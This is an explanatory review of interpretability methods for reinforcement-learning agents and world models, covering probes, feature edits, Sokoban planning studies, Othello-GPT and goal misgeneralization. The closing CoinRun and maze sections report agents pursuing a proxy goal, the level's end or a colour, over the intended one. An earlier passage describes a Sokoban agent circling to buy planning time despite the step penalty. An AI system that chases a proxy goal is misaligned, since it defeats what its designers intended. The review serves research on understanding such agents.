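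A good test also predicts when the agent's move should not change. If the ball will land one column to the left of the paddle, shifting the encoded landing place three columns right should reverse the agent's move, while shifting it further left should leave the move unchanged. If behaviour follows such predictions, the later layers respond to this direction as if it represented the variable. But this doesn't show that they normally rely on it alone.

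If pushing the features along the probe's direction doesn't change the agent's output, that is weaker evidence than a push that does, because other copies of the information can counteract the push. For example, if h = (y, y) and the output depends on the sum of the two copies, changing only the first from −1 to +1 raises the sum from −2 to 0, whereas changing both would raise it to +2.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied pushes to a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next so that an agent can practise on the predictions instead of the real game. The study examined two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which gradually turns noise into an image.

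Zhang first fitted linear and nonlinear probes to 10,000 frames per game. The scores below are R², the measure that Conrad and colleagues used for numerical labels. R² is negative when a probe does worse than guessing the average. Each world model's score comes from its best layer on Breakout.

| Features and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
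| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained network, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |

The nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher, so linear probes could read most of the same information. Linear probes located the ball more accurately in Pong, where they scored 0.97 and 0.98. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, however, only the nonlinear probe could read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, scoring 0.91 compared with −0.27 for the linear probe.

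The paddle's score is not evidence of learning, because a linear probe could already read the paddle's position from the pixels. The negative scores for the ball are also less informative than they seem, because the probes were overfitting. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, whereas a well-regularized probe would have predicted the average and scored about 0. This overfitting probably lowered the other baselines as well.

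Zhang then pushed the features in layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for Breakout changed. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the push, for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

That correlation is weak evidence for the conclusion. For small pushes along any direction that affects the output, KL divergence grows roughly with α², and α and α² have a correlation of about 0.97 over evenly spaced pushes starting at zero. Zhang reports no pushes along random directions, which would show whether the probes' directions were special. KL divergence also measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

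At a push of 40, the change was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball (0.033 against 0.002). Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. The same push may also correspond to a much larger movement of the paddle than of the ball, which could explain the difference instead.

Liu and Chen (August 2026) used a more demanding test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They then edited its 192-unit memory once, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let it predict the next 12 steps without further input. The predictions had to match a simulator's results for that velocity, and match them better than predictions made after no edit, a random edit or an edit meant for a different change.

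Velocity edits confined to four directions passed this test. These directions came from comparing the network's memory with and without the change, not from a probe. Edits to an object's position failed because they were not specific enough. Liu and Chen cite Zhang's pushes as evidence that probe directions can alter predictions, but not as evidence that an edited state can produce the intended future.

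### Replacing a value with one from another state

The third test takes the new value from a real state. If h* is the features of this second state, the donor, the edit is

h′ = h + ((h* − h) · w)w.

The result has the donor's value along w and keeps everything else from the original state. If the agent's behaviour shifts towards what suits the donor's value, that value is enough to change the decision. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may not use this direction, or it may also encode the information elsewhere.

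Although the replacement value is real, the resulting combination of feature values may not be. In the ball-and-paddle game, the features could encode a landing column that is impossible given the ball's position and heading. The edit can also work for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 (cited in *Refit the Probe*). Suppose feature a tracks which side the ball will land on but doesn't affect the output, while feature b is always 0 in practice but would affect the output if it changed. The researcher uses the direction w = (1, 1)/√2 for the edit.

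| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Original state (ball on the left) | −1 | 0 |
| Donor state (ball on the right) | 1 | 0 |
| Original state after the edit | 0 | 1 |

The edit sets b to 1, a value it never takes in play, and the output changes as if the network had read the ball's side from a. An ordinary probe would give no weight to a feature that never varies. But researchers often standardise features before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by its feature's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This division can give a large weight to a feature that barely varies.

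Researchers can also replace the entire feature vector with the one from another sequence, the donor. *Refit the Probe* did this at one position near the end of a pretrained 24-layer Mamba network fine-tuned on parity. The swap moved the network's score for the donor's answer 97.5% of the way to its value in the donor sequence, although removing the probe's direction there had shown no clear effect. This shows that the vector carries nearly all the information needed for the answer, but not which directions within it matter.

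### A "confusion" direction in a world model

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) combined removal and replacement. Aadithiyan trained a small world model based on DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising on its own model's predictions. The main task was to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. A linear probe on the model's 256-unit memory predicted whether the latest observation had differed more than usual from the model's prediction.

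The probe's score also reflected earlier steps. A running count of surprising steps, in which each step counts 5% less than the one after it, accounted for 80% of the variation in the score, compared with 52% for the latest step's surprise alone. Aadithiyan calls this accumulated surprise "confusion".

Removing the probe's direction changed its score by −0.586. Removing each of 50 random directions of matched scale changed it by an average of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Aadithiyan also replaced the value along the probe's direction with one from an otherwise similar real state with the opposite level of confusion, which changed the score by −0.761.

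These immediate effects are almost guaranteed. Removing the direction that a probe reads must change the probe's score. Removing a random direction should hardly change it, because in 256 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the probe's. The comparison with 50 random directions therefore shows that the edit worked, but not that the model uses the information.

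The effect on later steps is more informative. 81% of the change remained after one step, 60% after five and 50% after ten, so the model carries the information forward in its memory. This could happen simply because a recurrent network copies much of its memory from one step to the next.

Aadithiyan also added a rule that applies a threshold to the probe's score to decide when to check a real observation instead of relying on the model's predictions. Removing the confusion direction reversed the rule's decision in 82% of cases, compared with 25% for random directions. But removing the confusion direction had no more effect than removing random ones on two outcomes that didn't involve the probe: how far the model's imagined future drifted from the real one, and how well the model reconstructed the next observation.

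Among five separately trained models, the effect on the probe's score appeared in all five and the effect on the rule in three. The error in predicting the next step didn't clearly change in any of them. Aadithiyan describes the direction as "causally load-bearing" but accepts that it doesn't determine short-term prediction accuracy. The experiments support the claim that the memory keeps a record of recent surprise, but they provide little evidence that the model uses that record to make its predictions.

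### A null result in puzzle-solving networks

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang measured the effect of removal on the task itself. Their networks solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more slowly than the other. The networks learn from solved puzzles and, unlike game-playing agents, don't choose actions or receive rewards from an environment.

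By the final update, linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell's digit also appeared elsewhere in its row, column or box. Yet removing the probes' directions changed performance only slightly, about as much as removing random directions. Performance did depend on the states themselves, since setting the slower state to zero throughout lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it at the last update with the state from another puzzle lowered the share by 66.7 points.

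In mazes, probe accuracy also failed to show which state mattered at each update. At the final update, a probe could recognise a valid path from either state with over 90% accuracy. Replacing the faster state partway through with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slower state had little effect until the last update.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role. The results support this, but they don't rule out that the networks use information about rule violations. Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe's direction but didn't report whether a new probe could still find the information. If these networks store it redundantly, as the networks in *Refit the Probe* did, removing that direction would have left most of it in place.

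Some of their other results fit that explanation. For each property, they fitted probes with five random seeds and compared the directions. The directions for Sudoku violations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. Probes that read from the slower state whether a maze cell is a junction scored 77.8%, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07. When nearly unrelated directions give similar scores, removing one of them is a poor test of whether the network uses the information.

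### Choosing fair comparisons

Random directions are a fair comparison only if removing them changes the features by a similar amount. The features may vary far more along a probe's direction than along a typical random one, so removing the probe's direction may change them more. *Refit the Probe* also tested random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe's. Across 32 comparisons, removing these lowered performance by at most 0.4%, so the size of the change didn't explain the damage from removing the probe's direction.

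The pretrained Mamba network had the opposite problem. On parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it lowered performance by only 0.02%. The edit was too small to test whether the network used the information.

The researcher should also check that an edit does not change other variables. In the ball-and-paddle game, the researcher can fit separate probes for the paddle's column and the ball's height, then confirm that their readings stay the same after an edit to the landing column. However, if an edit moves the ball itself, the predicted landing column should change too.

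The network's output should also remain normal after features are removed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed features from a language model that was answering true-or-false questions and confirmed that it still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing features that affected both a truth probe and the model's output reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mainly affected the probe and 1% for random features.

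An agent's total score is a poor measure of an edit's effect, because one changed move can alter everything that follows. A random edit that causes a single early mistake might lose as many points as an edit that changes every move. A more precise test is to record states from unedited play, apply each edit to the same states, and count how often the next action changes in the predicted way. Researchers can then run full episodes to see whether those changes affect reward.

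## What do probes show about planning in a Sokoban agent?

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined linear probes with interventions to test whether an agent plans. Their agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no component for predicting what its moves will do. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

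1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Probes can test the first condition and interventions the third. The evidence for the second is the weakest.

### The puzzle and the agent

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid, here 8 × 8, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

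The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. The layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on.

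Each position in the memory corresponds to a square on the board because the layers are convolutional. Each layer outputs an 8 × 8 grid and computes a square's new values from the values at that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The 32 numbers at each position are therefore a natural place to store facts about the matching square. They can also reflect distant parts of the board, because information can travel one square per layer, or nine squares per move, and the network also sends a summary of the whole grid to every position.

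### Two labels that describe the future

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next enter each square and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up. For the second label, the box's current square and the square to its right get "right", the next square gets "up", and squares that no box will leave get "never". Once the box leaves its first square, that square's label changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off it.

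A researcher can assign these labels only after the episode ends, and two agents facing the same board can produce different labels. The probe therefore tests whether the features predict what this agent will do, whether or not that is the best choice.

Sokoban's moves have no randomness and the trained agent always takes its highest-rated action, so the board and the agent's memory contain enough information to determine its future moves. The probe tests whether the features at a single square encode the relevant part of that future linearly.

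### Probe scores and the baseline

Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. The smaller probe received the 32 values at one square and had 160 weights, 32 for each possible answer. The larger one received the values from a 3 × 3 patch and had 1,440 weights. The baseline probes received the contents of the same squares on the board instead of the agent's features.

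Most squares have the label "never", so they reported macro F1, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. The table averages their F1 scores over the five answers and gives the range across the agent's three layers.

| What the probe received | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's features, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Agent's features, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
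| Board contents, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board contents, 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The larger patch improved the baseline scores much more than it improved the scores from the agent's features. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores most of its information about a square at that square's own position.

The one-square baseline is very weak. Its only input is which of seven things the square contains, such as a wall or a box, so it has to give the same answer for every empty floor square. It never correctly predicted up, down or left. The 3 × 3 baseline can detect a neighbouring wall but not a target five squares away. These comparisons show that a linear probe can't read the labels from a square's immediate surroundings, but they don't show how much it could learn from the whole board.

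The paper's appendix also reports results for 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches. A 7 × 7 patch covers 49 of the 64 squares when centred near the middle of the board, but only 16 when centred on a corner. Again, the larger patches helped the baseline much more than the probes on the agent's features. But these baselines are still linear, and the direction of a push depends on combinations of walls, boxes and targets that a weighted sum can't capture.

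An untrained network of the same design would be a better comparison, because it also combines information from distant squares. Bush and colleagues don't report that comparison. The closest substitute is their probes of copies of the agent saved during training. The probes' scores rose quickly early on, but the labels changed too, because they depend on how each copy behaves. A cleaner test would feed the trained agent's recorded games to an untrained network and probe it for the same labels.

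Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". If it did, a probe on a whole layer should be able to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, but they did only slightly better than a baseline that received the whole board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of routes, without a linear code for when it will take each step.

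### How the decoded plan develops

Drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board shows the plan, and the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how the routes develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before it could act. The probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks, so the decoded routes predicted what the agent later did more accurately.

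In many examples, one route grew forward from a box while another grew backward from a target until they met. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

The researchers' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from levels they designed by hand. In one, the decoded route first took a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's only way to another box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced it. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a route during an episode, a new route formed around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in only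 three of five. These examples show that the decoded routes can change in sensible ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary levels.

A more systematic test used levels with a corridor, with one box beside a target at the entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target earns a point but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps at corridor length 2, two at length 10 and three at length 14. This fits the idea that a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push. But any process that passes information gradually across the board could produce the same pattern, even if it doesn't compare plans.

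### Changing the plan

To change the agent's plan at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for the desired answer to the square's 32 values in one layer. They did this in levels where the agent normally took a short route to its goal but could also take a long one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In one set of 200 levels, the two routes were paths for the agent, and in another set of 200, they were routes for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

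The controls were random vectors of similar length. Each figure is an average over five probes or five sets of random vectors, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
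| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The probe vectors worked much better on average than the random vectors, and more consistently. In layer 3, the random vectors had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. This is probably because an agent with only two paths will take the long one if an edit disrupts the short one in almost any way. Consistent with this, removing the "never" edits reduced the success rate much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing in the table because random vectors rarely worked there.

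Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They built 200 corridor levels that it could never solve without extra thinking time. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve many of them. The edits therefore had some of the same effect as the extra time. Merely disrupting the agent's usual behaviour wouldn't have been enough, because it still had to complete the rest of the level itself.

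In these levels, how well an edit worked depended on the layer. In layer 2, edits to the agent's path worked very well, but edits to the box's route worked no better than random ones. Probes could decode box routes well from that layer, so a high probe score didn't guarantee that an edit there would work.

The same mismatch appeared in other networks. In a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move, probes read box routes somewhat better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to those routes worked much better in layer 6. In a non-recurrent network with 24 blocks, edits worked very well in the first block, although probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that these networks may form or change their plans in one layer and keep a readable copy in others.

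### Plans or learned heuristics?

Before this work, the main evidence that DRC agents plan was their behaviour. They solve Sokoban levels well and solve more when they have extra time before the first move. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that complex learned heuristics could instead produce behaviour that only looks like planning.

They reply that the probe results, the gradual improvement of the routes and the interventions are all consistent with planning. They add that the routes and the benefit from extra time appeared together in training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and copies with higher probe scores solved more additional levels when given five extra steps. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because almost any two abilities that improve early in training will be correlated across saved copies.

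Bush and colleagues also cite results from unfamiliar levels. Routes still formed between boxes and targets when there were five or six boxes instead of four, and even when the agent was missing from the board. They can't explain why the routes later disappeared in some of the levels without an agent.

Together, these results are strong evidence against one kind of heuristic, a rule that picks the next move directly from the board without representing later moves. The network might still use heuristics to build its routes. For example, it might extend arrows across free squares and erase them at obstacles without estimating how good a complete plan is.

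Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a search generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and chooses the best. In a DRC agent they trained, they found a plan but no clear search. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the agent's need for extra time didn't match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed for the same level. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the agent might search in a way they didn't test for.

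The agent also seemed to walk in circles to get more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes circled without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The F1 score of the decoded box routes also rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere.

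### Edits on difficult levels

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the interventions by Bush and colleagues for using simple handmade levels. They tested their own probes on difficult levels from a standard collection, changing the predicted direction at one square. Their edit raised the probe's score for the new direction to a fixed level and reduced its scores for the other answers to zero.

The box probe had an F1 of 86.4%, and its edits changed the box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72.3%, and its edits worked 7.1% of the time. Bush and colleagues found the reverse, with edits to the agent's path working best. But the tests differ, and changing one direction at one square is harder than discouraging the agent from taking an entire path.

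Taufeeque and colleagues also report a best-case figure of 82.5% for the box probe, which counts a success when at least one of the three alternative directions worked. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. The higher figure isn't evidence of such resistance, because if each direction worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time.

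### From probes to individual channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of the same network's plan from its internal parts without a probe. They identified 59 of the 96 channels in its three layers as path channels. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. Some channels represent moves in the next ten steps or so, and others represent later moves. The network can therefore store two different directions for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

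To test whether the agent needs the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

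Next, they examined the weights that connect the channels and identified several steps:

- Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route beside them.
- Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Extending straight ahead is stronger than turning.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
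- If two routes lead in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

They tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route stayed active after a couple of moves, but when they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which allowed the agent to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main results also held in four other networks they trained.

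This mechanism partly supports both sides. The extension weights encode where each move leads, so the network predicts some consequences of its actions. It also keeps competing routes active and selects one, which the 2024 study had not found. But a route's strength doesn't reflect how many steps it takes. The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network meets the second condition for planning if marking a route as blocked counts as evaluation, but not if evaluation requires comparing the total reward each route would bring.

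Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits also depends on what counts as evaluation.

The 2025 study also concludes that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. For the agent's own movements, edits to the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits along the probe's direction. For box movements, the probe's direction was nearly as effective as the channels, at 82.5% compared with 86.3%, with overlapping margins of error. The probes' figures are identical to the best-case results from 2024, which came from difficult levels, whereas the 2025 study normally used medium ones.

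### Can a probe read another agent's intent?

Sokoban suits probing unusually well because the important facts belong to particular squares and the agent's memory has a place for each square. In a small version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues found little evidence that the agent represented its next entry into a square. Probes worked better when they covered only entries within the next 16 steps, but the researchers were unsure what the agent was representing.

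A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, extended the method to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a small grid and must reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. Each knows its own goal but must infer its partner's goal from the partner's movements. The author trained a modified DRC network and fitted linear probes to one agent's memory to predict which corridor its partner was heading for. Macro F1 rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

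The rise shows that the memory contains information about the partner's goal, but the post reports no baseline on the raw board. After five steps, the partner's position may already reveal its corridor, so the memory might only need to record where the partner is.

The intervention gave little evidence that the agent used the information. Adding the probe's vector slightly changed the probabilities of the next action, but not the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. The author suggests that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal differs from the one the policy uses. Alternatively, the agent may correct the edit at the next step, when it sees its partner again.

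The two agents also shared weights. The author warns that the probe might be detecting an effect of the shared weights instead of an inference from the partner's behaviour, and plans to train separate networks.

A second attempt used agents trained on the cooking game Overcooked. Their network compresses the board into 64 numbers, none of them reserved for a particular square. Adding a probe's vector for "dish" to one agent's features lowered the team's score by 20 points. But the edit couldn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it, so the author couldn't tell whether it had changed the agent's information about dishes or just disrupted its play.

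## When would separability be evidence that an agent understands its task?

Probes can read a route from the Sokoban agent's memory, and editing that route can redirect the agent. Whether the agent therefore understands Sokoban depends partly on what "understand" means, which philosophers and AI researchers disagree about. It also depends on whether the researcher has identified the right variable. Two variables that always coincide in training give identical probe scores, and a network can encode one variable far more strongly than another that it uses just as much.

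### A definition that a network could meet

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that doesn't require consciousness or language. A system understands a property of some target, such as which moves are legal in a board game, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as a model of the target and is accurate enough for its purpose.
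- This model tracks the property without memorising examples.
- Stable links connect the model to the target, such as fixed rules for turning a game position into inputs and outputs into moves.
- The system itself can use the model to work out the property.

The last condition limits what a researcher can conclude from a probe. The researcher fits the probe after training, and the agent never runs it. Freeborn therefore treats a probe's success as evidence that the features contain certain information, not as part of the system's own competence. If a large nonlinear probe has to calculate the ball's landing column from simpler facts in the features, the agent itself may never make that calculation.

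To check for memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing something that doesn't affect the property and seeing whether the system's answer stays about the same:

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω)),

where ω is a situation, π is the irrelevant change and p̂ is the system's answer. In the ball-and-paddle game, π might be a new background colour. A system can pass this test for some changes and fail it for others, so understanding in this sense comes in degrees.

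### The Othello example

One of Freeborn's examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. The model learned to predict the next square played from the sequence of squares so far, without being given the board or the rules. It wasn't a reinforcement learning agent, since it received no reward, but researchers can ask the same questions about its features.

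The model almost always predicted legal moves in new games, even when Li and colleagues had removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data. Nonlinear probes identified whether a square was black, white or empty with error rates as low as about 2%, but such probes failed on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change which disc the probe detected on one square. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

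In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could also read the board if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Suppose owner is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and turn is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is then black when owner × turn is +1. If the features encode owner and turn along separate directions, colour has the same form as the "same half of the screen" label, and no flat boundary separates black discs from white ones. A linear probe for colour would then fail because of the choice of labels, even though the features encode the board.

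Freeborn concludes that the model has a systematic understanding of the game and the state of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) further supports the claim that such models represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and, without supervision, matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### The sceptics' case

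Some sceptics would reject the definition itself. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that imitate competence without grasping meaning. On this view, an agent that meets Freeborn's conditions is a good predictor, but it can still lack understanding altogether. Freeborn partly allows for this, since he doesn't claim to analyse the everyday meaning of "understanding" and says that meeting his conditions may not be enough for stronger kinds, such as the ability to explain causes and mechanisms.

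Other sceptics accept that experiments can test for understanding but want a harder test, because they would expect a model that had really grasped the board to use it for more than predicting moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets with randomly generated outputs and examined how the models extended these to new inputs. For example, a model that relied on the board would tend to treat different sequences of moves alike if they led to the same position. The models scored poorly, even though they had predicted legal moves nearly 100% of the time. The paper concludes that they don't use the board when they learn new tasks.

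This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that information about the board affects the original model's move predictions. The fine-tuning results show that the same kind of information doesn't guide what such models learn next. Freeborn's definition concerns one property at a time, so a model could understand which moves are legal without using the board for anything else. A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model understands Othello, because it can't transfer what it learned.

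Sceptics can also point to the uneven abilities of neural networks. Freeborn agrees that their understanding is often "fractured", made up of rules that each work in some cases but don't combine into a general one. He cites a study of arithmetic in language models that found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general method.

A high separability score can't distinguish local rules from a general one if the test covers only cases where the local rules work. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of all possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for a long time before rising sharply. If its output layer was linear, its last-layer features already separated the training pairs by correct answer while its accuracy on the others was still low.

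### Variables that coincide in training

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the right end, next to a wall. Suppose one researcher labels each frame by whether the coin is visible, and another by whether the end wall is visible. If the two labels agree on every frame, both researchers will fit the same probe and get the same score, because fitting uses only the features and the labels. A score of 0.99 is then equally good evidence for both variables.

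The probe might not even respond to the variable it is named after. Suppose an agent has a coin feature that is 1 when the coin is visible and a wall feature that is 3 when the wall is visible, and both are otherwise 0. Many sets of weights fit the training frames perfectly. A ridge regression with a weak penalty chooses the smallest ones, and its output is close to

0.1 × coin feature + 0.3 × wall feature.

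With a cut-off of 0.5, this "coin probe" mainly detects the wall:

| Frame shows | Coin feature | Wall feature | Probe's output | Probe's answer to "is there a coin?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | No |
| Coin only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | No (wrong) |
| Wall only | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | Yes (wrong) |

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They fitted classifiers to the features of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard property of its inputs, using new labels that depended equally on both properties. When each property predicted the labels well, both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

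### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right end. Here too, the training reward was the same whether an agent pursued the coin or the right end of the level. To test which one the agents pursued, the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

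An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

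When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much more likely to pursue it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as a substitute for the goal until the goal had appeared across quite a large area. So an agent can follow the wrong variable even when it doesn't coincide perfectly with the right one.

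Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic and the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the actor seemed to follow a rule like "move right". The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Both received input from the same image-processing layers, so a probe on those layers couldn't have shown which cue each relied on.

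Colour and shape can coincide in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A probe for "line" and a probe for "yellow object" would have received identical labels in the agent's training mazes.

The CoinRun student in the distillation study by Guillet and colleagues solved more than half of the unseen levels and had highly separable features. But if the coin was at the right end of those levels too, neither result shows that the student was trying to reach the coin.

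### A probe test for the coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues didn't fit probes, but their test of the critic suggests how to design one. A researcher can collect equal numbers of the four kinds of frame in the table above: coin and wall, coin only, wall only, and neither. Where possible, the frames should come in pairs that differ only in whether the coin is drawn. The wall's visibility then doesn't predict the coin's, so a probe can beat 50% accuracy only by using features that respond to the coin.

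The researcher fits one probe for the coin and one for the wall, then tests both on new levels. The usual baselines are the same probes fitted to raw pixels and to the features of an untrained network.

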